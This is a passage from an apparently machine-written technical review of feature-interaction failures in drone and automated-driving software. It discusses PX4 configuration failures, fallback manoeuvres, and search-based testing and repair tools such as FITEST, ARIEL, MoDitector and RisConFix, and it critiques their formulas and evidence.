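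*CVE-2026-26742* (2026), an entry in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), illustrates the fourth premise. PX4 lets a pilot restart the motors quickly during an emergency in the air, when there is no time for pre-flight checks. In versions 1.12 to 1.15, the same exception also applied on the ground. If the pilot switched to manual mode and re-armed the drone within 5 seconds of an automatic landing, PX4 skipped every pre-flight check, including the one for a raised throttle. The emergency feature treated a landed drone as if it were still flying and disabled the checks that would have kept it on the ground. One case shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

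The fifth premise follows from the definition of a time-critical state. It doesn't apply to every contingency, since a drone hovering on a full battery has plenty of time. It also supports only the claim about harm. A wrong mode that is only a nuisance at an altitude of 100 metres may cause a crash at 2 metres, but flying lower doesn't make the wrong mode more likely.

One could also argue that interactions should be less frequent during a contingency, because failsafes often shut out other features. If a drone normally has ten active features and its failsafe leaves three, the number of pairs that could interact falls from 45 to three. Interactions may therefore be concentrated in the switch between modes and become less frequent once the simpler mode is running.

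"More frequent" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the hourly rate or the total number of failures. Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 hours, 10 of them in contingency states, and has 20 interaction failures, 8 of them in those states. The hourly rate is about 66 times higher in contingency states, but 12 of the 20 failures happen in ordinary flight. An engineer deciding where to test would want both figures.

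Accident records can't easily show whether interactions are more common in emergencies, because whether people report an interaction depends partly on how much harm it does. If interactions were equally common in emergencies and in normal operation, but people reported 90% of those in emergencies and 10% of the rest, the records would show nine times as many in emergencies. There are therefore good grounds for thinking that interactions do more harm when time is short. It is plausible that they also happen more often then, but nothing above establishes this.

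Feature interactions will matter more as emergency software becomes more capable. Nagarajan and colleagues want drones to decide on board which goals to give up after a fault, instead of following a fixed procedure. They recommend flight tests specifically for emergent behaviour, because the new decision-making would have to work with all the existing functions.

### Fallback manoeuvres in self-driving cars

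A highly automated car has no human driver to take over, so software has to detect a fault and carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping. Zheng and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into two groups. Reactive methods wait until the software detects that the situation has changed, then adjust or replace the ordinary driving commands. Proactive methods prepare for several possibilities before it is clear which will occur. For example, if a car in the next lane might cut in, a reactive planner drives normally until it detects the cut-in, then brakes to a stop. A proactive planner plans the first stretch of driving so that it can still respond safely whether or not the other car cuts in.

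Some reactive methods come with a mathematical guarantee. For each mode m, engineers look for a set of states Sₘ such that

for every x in Sₘ, there is a command u with fₘ(x, u) in Sₘ

Here x is the car's state, such as its position and speed, and fₘ(x, u) is its next state in mode m after command u. If all the states in Sₘ are safe, a car that starts inside the set can stay safe for as long as the mode lasts. The guarantee doesn't cover a car that is outside the set when the mode begins, and the ordinary driving functions may have put it there.

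Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 108 km/h, with no room to steer around it. With healthy brakes, the car can decelerate at 8 m/s² and stop in 56 metres, so the ordinary driving function is correct to start braking at 60 metres. A fault that halves the braking force raises the stopping distance to 113 metres. The fallback correctly applies all the remaining force at once, but this prevents a collision only if the car is more than 113 metres from the queue. If the fault occurs at 70 metres, no command can prevent the collision, and the car hits the queue at about 66 km/h even with all the remaining braking force.

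A proactive planner could prevent it by slowing down early enough to stop even if the brakes partly failed. The vehicle would then drive more slowly on every trip to guard against a rare fault, and Zheng and colleagues treat this trade-off between safety and efficiency as central to the subject. They find that engineers handle internal faults mostly with reactive methods and increasingly use proactive ones for the behaviour of other road users. Engineers therefore usually handle brake faults reactively, which leaves this gap. Planning for every possible sequence of modes isn't practical either, because the number grows so fast that three modes over ten time steps already give 59,049 sequences.

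The fallback can also conflict with functions that are still running. If it steers towards the hard shoulder, lane keeping may steer the car back, unless the integration component ignores lane keeping, as it did for planned lane changes in Zibaeenejad and colleagues' study. Two functions may classify the car's mode differently. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating a cut-in as certain once its estimated probability exceeds 0.95. If the fallback used a threshold of 0.8 and cruise control used 0.95, at 0.9 the fallback would brake while cruise control maintained speed.

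Zheng and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with a proactive planner that keeps safe options open and a reactive filter that checks the planner's commands. In the brake example, the planner would have to keep the car at least 113 metres from the queue until the car had slowed down, so that the filter's guarantee still held when the fault occurred.

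## Searching simulated traffic for failures, and repairing the rules

Search-based testing automatically looks for failures that depend on exact timing, like the crash under the bridge. A program runs the vehicle's software in a simulator, measures how close each run came to breaking a requirement, and alters the most promising scenarios to get closer. The simulation can include the physics that Juarez Dominguez's models left out, but the testing proves nothing about scenarios it has not run.

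In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues used such a search to look for feature-interaction failures. They tried their method, FITEST, on driving software from the Luxembourg company IEE.

### The car and its test scenarios

The software had four features, which were responsible for five safety requirements.

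| Feature | Requirement | How the search measured closeness to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian protection | Don't hit pedestrians | Distance to the pedestrian |
| Emergency braking | Don't hit cars | Distance to the car ahead |
| Sign recognition | Stop at stop signs | One divided by the car's speed |
| Sign recognition | Obey the speed limit | One divided by the excess speed |
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance | Difference between the actual and the safe distance |

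All four features command the brakes and throttle, and cruise control and sign recognition also steer. Even pedestrian protection and emergency braking can cause trouble, because they accelerate the car back to its earlier speed once a danger has passed.

The integration component checks a set of conditions at every time step to decide which feature's command to apply. In some conflicts, the right choice depends on the situation. If a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds through, cruise control accelerates while sign recognition brakes. Braking is right only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind. FITEST needs access to the integration component's conditions, but it can treat suppliers' features as black boxes.

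IEE's engineers had built the features as Simulink models, which can run before the final software exists. The researchers connected these models to PreScan, the simulator that Zibaeenejad and colleagues also used. The features' commands change the car's motion, which changes what the sensors detect at the next step.

Each scenario contained the car under test, one car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. Nine numbers described it: the pedestrian's starting position (two numbers), speed and direction; the speeds of both cars; the positions of the leading car and the sign; and the density of fog on a ten-step scale. The researchers chose fog because it impaired the car's detection of objects more than rain or snow did. IEE's experts suggested including only these few objects to keep the simulations simple. With no car behind the one under test, the search could not find cases in which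 hard braking causes a rear-end collision.

### A score from 0 to 3

FITEST looks for a run that meets three conditions: the integration component uses a particular branch of its rules, it replaces a feature's command with a less safe one, and the car breaks a requirement that feature is responsible for. FITEST measures how far each run is from meeting each condition.

The branch distance, B, is zero when the run reaches the branch and grows with how far the conditions were from sending it there. The failure distance, F, comes from the table above and is zero when the car breaks the requirement. The overriding distance, U, compares the command f that the feature issued with the command c that the actuator received. For the brakes, where more is normally safer, the printed formula is

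U = c − f if f < c, and 0 otherwise

For the throttle, where less is safer, it is the other way round:

U = f − c if c < f, and 0 otherwise

FITEST sums U over the actuators that the feature controls. The paper gives no version of U for steering, where neither direction is generally safer.

These distances come in different units, so FITEST first converts each one with x/(x + 1). This turns 0 into 0, 1 into 0.5 and 9 into 0.9, and never quite reaches 1. The score at each time step is then

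| Progress so far | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Branch not reached | B + 1 + 1 | Above 2, up to 3 |
| Branch reached, no unsafe override | U + 1 | Above 1, up to 2 |
| Branch reached, unsafe override | F | 0 to 1 |

The run's score is the lowest value at any step. Only one distance varies within each row, so there is no need to compare metres with percentages of braking.

Suppose pedestrian protection requests 80% braking and the integration component applies only 20%. Because f is larger than c, U is 0 for the brakes. If both throttle commands are zero, U is 0 there too. If the run has also reached the branch, the score depends only on the distance to the pedestrian. It is 3/4 = 0.75 at 3 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0 in a collision. If 20% were requested and 80% applied instead, U would be 60 and the score would be 60/61 + 1, or about 1.98. A run that missed the branch by a raw distance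 of 4 would score 0.8 + 2 = 2.8.

The printed formula for U also gives zero when the two commands are equal. If pedestrian protection requests 80% and gets 80%, the formula counts this as an unsafe override, although the researchers' definition requires the car to receive a less safe command. With the printed formula, a scenario can therefore reach the last row of the table without any override. Extending the first case of each formula to cover equal commands, and adding a small constant to that case, would fix this.

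The looser formula, the one printed, has an advantage when timing matters. The score combines the three distances at a single time step, but an override can cause a crash and end before the impact. In the cruise-control crash, for instance, the brake command was getting through again by the time the car hit the obstacle. The printed formula would still score that run zero, whereas a strict one would not, because there was no override at the moment of impact.

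Two of the failure distances don't match their descriptions either. The stop-sign distance is zero whenever a car that has detected the sign is travelling at 5 km/h or more, as almost any car approaching a stop sign would be. The accompanying text gives a more sensible condition, that the speed never falls below 5 km/h. The cruise-control failure distance is zero when the car is exactly at the safe distance, which is where a perfect cruise control would keep it.

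### How the search closes in

Nobody knows in advance which requirement might fail under which rule, so FITEST has a separate objective for every combination of a branch and a requirement. With 20 branches and five requirements, it would have 100 objectives. The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate as many random scenarios as there are objectives, spread widely over the possible inputs.
2. Simulate them and score each one on every objective.
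3. If a scenario scores zero on an objective, save it in an archive and drop that objective.
4. For each remaining objective, keep only the scenario that came closest.
5. Combine pairs of the kept scenarios, add small random changes, correct impossible results such as a leading car that starts behind, and return to step 2.

Most searches of this type keep a constant number of scenarios, called the population. FITEST keeps only the scenario closest to each unachieved objective, so its population shrinks as it achieves objectives. One scenario can also be the closest to several objectives, which reduces the population further. After achieving 30 of 100 objectives, the search would keep at most 70 scenarios and perhaps far fewer.

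This is because a single simulation could take a few minutes. MOSA, the earlier algorithm that FITEST adapts, normally keeps 50 scenarios, and in a preliminary trial it took more than 24 hours to complete ten rounds. At that rate, roughly three minutes per scenario, a 12-hour search can run only about 240 scenarios.

### What FITEST found

IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of integration rules for the same four features, so the researchers had two systems to test. They ran the search on each system 20 times with the combined score, 20 times with a score that left out overriding, and 20 times with branch distance alone. Each run had a 12-hour limit, for a total of 1,440 hours. The table shows the mean number of feature-interaction failures per run.

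| What guided the search | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, overriding and failure distances | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branch and failure distances | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branch distance alone | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The combined score was significantly better from the third hour onwards, and all three searches had levelled off by the tenth.

Every run reached every branch of the integration component, including the runs that found almost no failures. Branch coverage would therefore have been 100% both for a search that found seven failures and for one that found none. A rule that lets cruise control override pedestrian protection does no harm on an empty road, so running it once shows little about whether it is safe.

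The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of branch distance somewhat. The study ended each search once it had achieved all its objectives, and the searches guided by branch distance alone achieved theirs, so they tried no further scenarios. The comparison with the middle row is fairer, and there the combined score still found more than twice as many failures.

The study compared ways of scoring scenarios within one algorithm. It did not compare FITEST with another search algorithm, or even with random scenarios. The researchers cited earlier work in which MOSA outperformed other algorithms at testing ordinary program code, but that doesn't show whether the shrinking population helps or hinders the search when testing driving software.

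### Does the feature pass alone?

To check whether a failure came from feature interaction, the researchers reran the scenario with only the feature responsible for meeting the broken requirement. A scenario counted as a feature-interaction failure if, for example, the car hit the pedestrian with all four features running but not with pedestrian protection alone.

This is a rare direct test of the idea behind the formal definition. It shows that the other features changed the outcome in that scenario, but it covers only one run, so it does not show that pedestrian protection is correct in general.

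A feature can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose a fault prevents pedestrian protection from detecting people in fog until they are 5 metres away. The car starts 60 metres from a crossing at 15 m/s, and a pedestrian steps into its lane after 4.5 seconds.

- **Pedestrian protection alone.** The car holds its speed and passes the crossing after 4 seconds. The pedestrian has not stepped out yet, so the feature passes without doing anything.
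- **All four features.** Cruise control slows the car to 10 m/s behind another vehicle, so it is still 10 metres away when the pedestrian steps out. At a deceleration of 8 m/s² it could stop in 6.3 metres, but pedestrian protection reacts only at 5 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h.

The check would count this as an interaction failure, although the defect is in pedestrian protection and cruise control worked correctly. The printed overriding formula would not exclude it, because the integration component passes on pedestrian protection's command in full and the two commands are equal. Comparing the speeds and positions of the cars in the two simulations would reveal the problem.

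The check can also miss an interaction if pedestrian protection fails on its own in the same scenario. The researchers excluded failures due to software architecture. All features in their models compute commands within the same time step, so the search could not find failures caused by late messages or by the order in which commands arrive.

IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures in two meetings. They watched each scenario with all the features and then with only the responsible feature. They agreed that interactions had caused all four failures, said they had not known about any of them, and identified ways to change the rules. This is good evidence that FITEST can find real problems, but the sample is small. Even if 53% of the failures had been false alarms, a random sample of four would include no false alarms about 5% of the time. The averages also count failing scenarios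 rather than faulty rules, and one faulty rule can produce several failing scenarios.

### Repairing the rules automatically

In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, the same researchers (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) presented ARIEL, a program that rewrites faulty integration rules. A simplified extract from one system shows the kind of rules ARIEL repairs. At each time step, the first rule whose condition holds determines which feature controls the car.

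1. A collision with a nearby pedestrian is imminent: pedestrian protection.
2. A collision with another object is imminent: emergency braking.
3. The car is slower than the one ahead: cruise control.
4. The car is above the speed limit and close to the sign: sign recognition.
5. The car has detected a stop sign: sign recognition.

Suppose the car ahead passes a 50 km/h sign well above the limit. Rule 3 applies while the car under test is slower than the car ahead, so the integration component never checks rule 4, and the car under test speeds too. ARIEL swapped rules 3 and 4 and made the sign rule apply from further away, to give the car time to slow down before the sign.

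The two systems in the study each had 204 rules, with 278 conditions between them. Finding the faulty one is difficult because each test runs the rules 1,200 times. By the end, passing and failing tests have used largely the same rules. Tarantula, a standard formula for locating faults, rates a statement s by

suspicion(s) = f(s) / (p(s) + f(s))

where f(s) is the share of failing tests that used the statement and p(s) is the share of passing tests that did. If every test used it, the suspicion is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and most statements end up with the same rating.

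ARIEL keeps the denominator but changes the numerator. It counts only the statements in use at the moment of failure, and it weights each failing test by how badly the car broke the requirement. Suppose two tests fail, with severities of 0.8 and 0.2, and every test has used rules X, Y and Z at some point. Rule X was in use when the first test failed, and rule Y when the second did. X gets a rating of 0.8/2 = 0.4, Y gets 0.2/2 = 0.1 and Z gets 0. ARIEL picks a statement at random in proportion to these ratings, so it is four times as likely to pick X as Y.

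Because ARIEL looks only at the rules in use at the moment of failure, it can flag the wrong rule when the mistake happened earlier. If pedestrian protection takes over too late because its distance threshold is too small, its rule is in use at the impact and ARIEL will flag it. But if a lower-ranked rule let cruise control speed up several seconds before, that rule is no longer in use when the car hits someone, and ARIEL will flag a different one.

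After choosing a statement, ARIEL can change a threshold, reverse a comparison, replace an arithmetic operator, or move the condition up or down the order. It makes at least one change, then runs all the tests on the new rules. If the new version is a partial improvement, such as one that violates a requirement less severely without making the others worse, ARIEL stores it and may build on it later. After eight attempts in a row without progress, it starts again from the original rules. It stops when one version passes every test.

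The developers had written nine tests for the first system, four of which failed, and seven for the second, two of which failed. Running the full set took 20 minutes on the first system and 30 on the second, so ARIEL could make few attempts. It needed an average of five hours (about 15 attempts) for the first system and 11 hours (about 22 attempts) for the second.

The researchers compared it with three simpler methods, giving each 20 runs of up to 16 hours.

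| Method | Runs that fixed all four failures (first system) | Runs that fixed both failures (second system) |
|---|---|---|
| ARIEL | 20 | 20 |
| Random search, several changes at once | 12 | 5 |
| Random search, one change | 0 | 0 |
| Genetic programming | 0 | 0 |

Genetic programming evolves a whole pool of candidate repairs. Even with a pool of ten instead of the usual 40, it never got beyond two rounds in 16 hours. The method was too slow here, and it is unclear how it would perform with faster simulations. The most informative comparison is between ARIEL and the method in the second row, which generated changes in the same way but did not build on partial repairs. The difference between their results therefore measures the benefit of storing partial repairs.

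In 14 of its 20 runs on the first system, the single-change search fixed three of the four failing tests with one random change. This seems to conflict with the researchers' statement that independent faults had caused the failures, and it is another reason not to treat the number of failures as the number of faults.

### Are the repaired rules safe?

ARIEL's repairs counted as successful if the rules passed the same nine or seven tests used to repair them, so a repair could still be wrong in other situations. In the simplified extract, the stop-sign rule is still below the cruise-control rule after the repair, so a car following a faster one would ignore a stop sign. The full rules may deal with this elsewhere, but ARIEL would change the order only if it made a test fail. An obvious precaution is to run a search like FITEST on the repaired rules, with scenarios that ARIEL has never used.

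The company's lead engineers discussed the repairs in two meetings. Before seeing ARIEL's repairs, they suggested their own, and in almost every case they wanted to add a rule for the situation that had failed. ARIEL never adds rules. The engineers came to prefer its approach because a longer list of rules is harder to maintain and can introduce new faults. They called ARIEL's repairs understandable and optimal, and said nobody could have worked them out by hand because people cannot predict the effects of changing thresholds and reordering rules. Nobody had tried the repairs on new scenarios, so "optimal" is too strong. But it matters that the engineers could understand the repairs, because they would have to defend them if the car crashed.

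ARIEL cannot fix a failure caused by a missing rule, so the engineers have to write that rule themselves. It also cannot help when all the features' commands are bad, because the rules only choose between those commands.

### Newer searches

FITEST (2018) and ARIEL (2020) relied on an integration component with explicit rules that a program could read and rewrite. Much of the recent work instead tests self-driving software made of modules that run in sequence. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. These modules are not features in the strict sense, since none is optional, but they raise the same question of whether a crash came from one module or from the combination.

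Unlike FITEST, *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for collisions in which exactly one module made an error in the last half-second, so that developers know what to fix. The team first ran two existing search tools for six hours each on Pylot, an open-source driving system. One tool found 98 collisions, 47 of which could not be attributed to a single module. The other found 265, 190 of which could not. In most of these, several modules had made errors before the crash.

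Those 237 collisions are not all interaction failures, since a collision in which perception and planning both made errors is not a combination of correct behaviours. Collisions in which no module made an error come closest to the strict definition, but the study puts any such cases in the same group and does not count them separately.

The modules also compensated for each other's errors. Wang and colleagues took 100 scenarios that normally ended safely and disturbed the output of one module at a time. The smallest disturbances, such as moving predicted positions by up to 10 centimetres, led to failure in only 1% to 3% of cases on average. The largest, such as moving them by up to a metre, did so in 19% to 45%. Testing each module separately would therefore flag many errors that the rest of the system can compensate for.

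MoDitector found about 217 single-module collisions, while the best existing tool found 79. To test whether the suspected module caused each collision, the researchers replayed the collision with that module's output corrected. FITEST does the reverse, keeping the responsible feature and removing the others. Correcting perception or prediction prevented about 89% of the collisions attributed to those modules. Correcting planning or control prevented 100%, but the "correct" output in those replays was to brake immediately, which would prevent many collisions whatever their cause.

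*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures that arise between modules. A language model proposes traffic scenarios with disturbances such as fog, a second program compares the car's behaviour with and without the disturbance, and a third uses the results to choose which scenarios to explore next. On a simulated highway, this method found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 14 when the programs did not share their results. On a roundabout, it found slightly fewer failures with sharing (52) than without (58).

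In this early work, Gu and colleagues disturb only perception, and the simulated car follows a simple fixed policy. They also count near misses and speeding as failures. The results offer some guidance on how to organise a search, but they don't show that interactions between modules caused the failures.

Interactions between whole cars are easier to demonstrate. In an example from Cavaleri and colleagues, a self-driving car avoids a pre-programmed vehicle that crosses its path. When the same driving software controls both vehicles, with their starting points and destinations unchanged, they collide because each responds to the other. Similarly, the two copies of Call ASAP kept each other's telephone busy.

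Their search tool, EVITA, favours scenarios in which cars change their plans often and in many different ways, rather than searching directly for collisions. It also favours scenarios with fewer cars, which are easier to debug. On the urban map, where the cars ran Baidu's Apollo software, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that searches directly for violations, found 30 of four kinds. In FITEST's results, too, a search that targeted overriding as well as failure found more failures than one that targeted failure but not overriding. In July 2026, Cavaleri and colleagues still wrote that few methods existed for testing interacting autonomous components, and they gave the work by Ben Abdessalem's group as their example for features within one car.

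All these results also depend on the simulator. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used both simple and detailed simulators to run scenarios with a pedestrian crossing the road, a car cutting in and a lane change. A simple simulator gives the software the true positions of objects and uses basic equations of motion, while a detailed one models the sensors and the car's physics. The same scenario can end in a failure in one simulator but not in the other. A false alarm in the simple simulator wastes time, but a failure that appears only in the detailed one is more serious, because the search may discard the scenario as safe.

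SimFusion uses paired runs to learn where the two simulators are likely to agree. It uses the faster one there and the detailed one everywhere else. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures that held up in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Simulation time forced FITEST to shrink its population and limited ARIEL to a couple of dozen attempts, so a similar approach might help both. Using a second simulator would also provide a check that the 2018 study lacked. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran both the original scenario and the pass-alone test in PreScan, so an error in its model of fog or braking could affect both.

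## Testing combinations of drone settings

FITEST and its successors vary the traffic around one fixed version of the software. Operators adjust drone software, so it also varies between owners. PX4 has 200 settings that a ground station can change, according to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), and the documentation gives many of them a range of valid values. Each range applies to a single setting, and some combinations of valid values crash the drone.

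*Exploration of Failures in an sUAS Controller Software Product Line* (Purandare and Cohen, 2024) gives an example from a simulated four-rotor drone. Pitch is forward or backward tilt, roll is sideways tilt, and a gain determines how strongly the drone corrects an error.

| Setting | Documented range | Default | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-rate gain, P | 0.01 to 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Roll-rate gain, P | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
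| Roll gain | 0 to 12 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Pitch-rate multiplier, K | 0.01 to 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum pitch rate | 0 to 1,800 | 220 | 110 |

The drone completed its mission with any one of these changes alone, but crashed soon after take-off with the first three together. With all five, it strayed from its path but finished the mission and landed safely. The documentation mentions a connection between only two of the settings, the pitch-rate P and K.

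### Why a range for each setting is not enough

Autopilots correct tilt with a PID controller, which adds three responses to an error, proportional to its present size (P), its accumulated total (I) and its rate of change (D). In PX4, K multiplies all three, so the documented ranges allow K times P to be anything from 0.0001 to 3, although the default is 0.15. In the example, raising K to 3 brought the product from 0.03 back up to 0.09, which may be why it helped.

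Control theory shows the same dependence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, start from a standard stability condition, which for positive gains and constants comes to

(P + a₁)(D + a₂) > I

where a₁ and a₂ depend on the vehicle. Suppose both constants are 1 and D is 0.5. An I of 3.5 is then unstable if P is 1, because 2 × 1.5 = 3, but stable if P is 2, because 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. No single upper limit on I is right.

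Real drones deviate from this formula because of noise and the details of the software, so RouthSearch uses simulated flights to correct the boundary. Testing all of the roughly 6 million combinations of ArduPilot's three gains would take 38 years at 200 seconds each. In 48 hours RouthSearch found an average of 3,853 bad combinations, while PGFuzz, an earlier tool that tries values at random, found 449. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92%, which they describe as the share of predicted misconfigurations that were real, so it doesn't account for the ones RouthSearch missed.

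They also found that the safe region depends on the flight mode. Gains that work throughout an ordinary mission may therefore fail when a failsafe changes the mode.

### Covering every pair with few tests

Eight settings with three values each have 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. At four to eight minutes per simulated flight, testing them all would occupy one computer for 18 to 36 days. Combinatorial testing needs far fewer flights because it covers every combination of values for any t settings, rather than for all eight.

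For pairs, t is 2. Eight settings form 28 pairs, and each pair of settings has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, for a total of 252. One flight gives every setting a value, so it covers 28 of the 252. Covering them all takes at least 252/28 = 9 flights.

Nine are enough for four settings, as this list shows. Any two columns contain each of the nine pairs of values once.

| Flight | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Setting D |
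|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nine flights cannot cover every pair of values for eight settings. Any two settings have nine pairs of values, so each pair would have to occur exactly once. Each value of a setting would then occur in three flights, so flight 1 would share its value of setting A with two other flights, its value of B with two more, and so on. These flights must all be different, because a flight that shared two values with flight 1 would repeat a pair. Eight settings would therefore require 16 other flights, and there are only eight.

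A list like this is called a covering array. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 13 as the smallest possible number of rows for eight settings with three values each. At one flight per row, the tests would take under two hours.

Covering combinations of more settings takes more tests. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, cite a minimum of 33 tests to cover every three-way combination of values among six three-valued settings. They also proved that 18 tests are the minimum for every three-way combination among 20 on/off settings, which have over a million configurations. One computation in the proof ran for almost 512 days. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that the minimum is generally unknown except for pairs of on/off settings. Testers can manage with slightly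 more tests than the minimum, so its exact value matters more to mathematicians.

The number of settings to test together depends on how many it takes to cause a failure. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which most failures involved at most four to six inputs. A pairwise array can catch some larger interactions, but only by chance.

Each test in a covering array also changes most of the settings at once, which is a problem for drones. If one value crashes the drone by itself, testers learn nothing from that flight about the 21 pairs that don't include it. Purandare and Cohen report that most configurations in an earlier pairwise test of PX4 failed, probably because they were so far from the defaults. In most of the 2024 study, Purandare and Cohen therefore changed only one or two settings at a time.

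### Thirty thousand simulated flights

The study covered 50 PX4 settings, most of which control tilt and movement. Each had five possible values: the default, the minimum, the maximum and two halfway points. This gives 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, configurations. In each test, an Iris quadcopter running PX4 1.12 flew the same eight-waypoint mission in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. A configuration passed if the drone reached every waypoint within the time allowed.

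The researchers tested each change from the defaults on its own, then every pair of changes. Finally, they tested all 6,561 combinations of eight settings related to pitch and roll, with three values each.

| Tests | Configurations | Failed | Share | Failed during take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 200 | 30 | 15.0% | 12 |
| Two changes | 19,600 | 7,814 | 39.9% | 2,576 |
| All combinations of eight settings | 6,561 | 3,194 | 48.7% | 2,448 |

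A busy server can make a simulated flight fail even when the drone's settings aren't at fault. The researchers therefore reran each failing single change four more times and each failing pair twice more, and counted only those that failed most of the time. They don't report routine reruns for the 6,561 configurations.

The pass criterion is crude. A wobbling drone passes if it finishes on time, and some failures are hardly surprising, such as those with a maximum horizontal speed of zero. Less obviously, the drone failed at both the lowest and highest values of the multiplier K but passed in between, so testers could miss some failures if they assume that risk only rises or only falls as a setting increases.

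### How many failures needed the combination

Only 2,530 of the 7,814 failing pairs, or 32.4%, joined two values that each passed alone. The other 5,284 contained at least one value that had already failed by itself. The published list of failing values also shows how many pairs of each kind there were:

| Pair | Number tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values pass alone | 14,148 | 2,530 | 17.9% |
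| At least one value fails alone | 5,452 | 5,284 | 96.9% |

Only the first row shows harmful interactions. Even if settings never affected each other, 27.8% of the pairs would have failed, because changing two settings gives two chances of choosing a bad value. The second chance accounts for slightly more than half of the rise from 15% to 39.9%, although Purandare and Cohen attribute the rise primarily to interactions. Still, an almost 18% chance of failure is a serious problem for an operator who combines two individually safe changes.

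The second row also contains interactions, but these are helpful. In 168 pairs, a value that failed alone no longer failed when a second setting was also changed. These pairs involved 12 different failing values, and the second setting often had no apparent connection to the first.

All 3,194 failures in the last set required a combination of settings, because the researchers had excluded every value that failed alone. But the 48.7% failure rate is not an estimate for drone settings in general. The researchers chose these eight settings partly because they expected complex interactions, and they included values close to failing ones. Most of the configurations also change far more than two settings.

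Nor are these 3,194 separate interactions. Any given pair of values occurs in 3⁶ = 729 of the configurations, so as few as five bad pairs could account for all the failures. A decision tree in the paper, which splits the configurations by their most influential settings, shows that some patterns were indeed simple:

| Pitch-rate P | Multiplier K | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Below 2 | 1% |
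| 0.03 | 3 | 56% |
| 0.08 or 0.15 | Below 2 | 77% |
| 0.08 or 0.15 | 3 | 49% |

Raising K helps when P is low and does harm when P is higher, as expected if the product of K and P matters. Almost no flight succeeded when K was 3 and the pitch-rate D had the highest of its three values, whatever the other settings were. That pair of settings accounts for about 23% of the failures, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that they found no failures from a simple two-way interaction.

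All these figures come from one simulated drone and one mission. The researchers cite forum posts about similar instability as the best current evidence that the results matter for real drones.

### Learning from earlier products

Testing can't cover every combination of settings, so another approach is to predict which ones deserve attention. *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?* (Khoshmanesh and Lutz, 2020) illustrates this with a building. Flood control shuts off the water main when it detects standing water, which disables the sprinklers that fire control needs. A new feature that shuts off the main in freezing weather resembles flood control, so it will probably conflict with fire control too.

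They tried this on an e-mail system with 21 pairs of features, ten of which had unwanted interactions. The best methods had accuracies between 0.75 and 1, but they trained on 80% of the pairs, which leaves about four for testing, so this difference may be a single pair.

Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz (2021), in *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications*, used the code instead. Their tool, FINCH, works in three steps:

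1. It runs existing products with unknown inputs and follows the possible paths through the code.
2. It records the functions and conditions on each path, and whether the path ended normally or in an unwanted interaction.
3. It trains a classifier to recognise failing paths in a new product.

| System | Features | Products | Normal paths | Failing paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 9 | 36 | 13,595 | 101 |
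| Elevator | 6 | 20 | 84 | 49 |
| Mine pump | 7 | 64 | 27,775 | 96 |

To test FINCH on new interactions, the researchers removed all data about one interaction, trained a classifier on the rest, and checked whether it recognised the missing one. The best classifier recognised every removed interaction in all three systems. Two others recognised 86% in the e-mail system. This test is probably easier than predicting interactions with a completely new feature. Encryption, for example, takes part in five of the ten e-mail interactions, so a classifier tested on one of them had already seen encryption in the other four.

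FINCH needs a specification that marks some paths as failures. A second version, GOLDFINCH, works without one by looking for features that read or write the same memory. It found 17 of the 19 known unwanted interactions in the three systems, but that figure doesn't show how many harmless pairs a developer would also have to examine.

Khoshmanesh and colleagues did not test drones. Similar tools could detect that P and K enter the same calculation, but this is true whatever their values, and a drone operator needs to know which values are dangerous.

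### Repairing settings in flight

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RisConFix*, try to correct bad settings after take-off. Their program monitors an ArduPilot drone for signs of trouble, such as straying more than 10 metres from its route for over ten readings in a row. If it finds any, it sends the problem, the current settings and the recommended ranges to a language model, which proposes new values. The program uploads them and tries again if the trouble continues, up to five times.

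In simulations of 1,421 bad configurations, the program repaired 97% using the model DeepSeek, in an average of 1.17 attempts. Using Qwen, it repaired 82%, in an average of 2.91 attempts. Han and colleagues compared the two models with each other, but not with the simpler remedy of restoring the default settings. They also measured speed in attempts rather than seconds.

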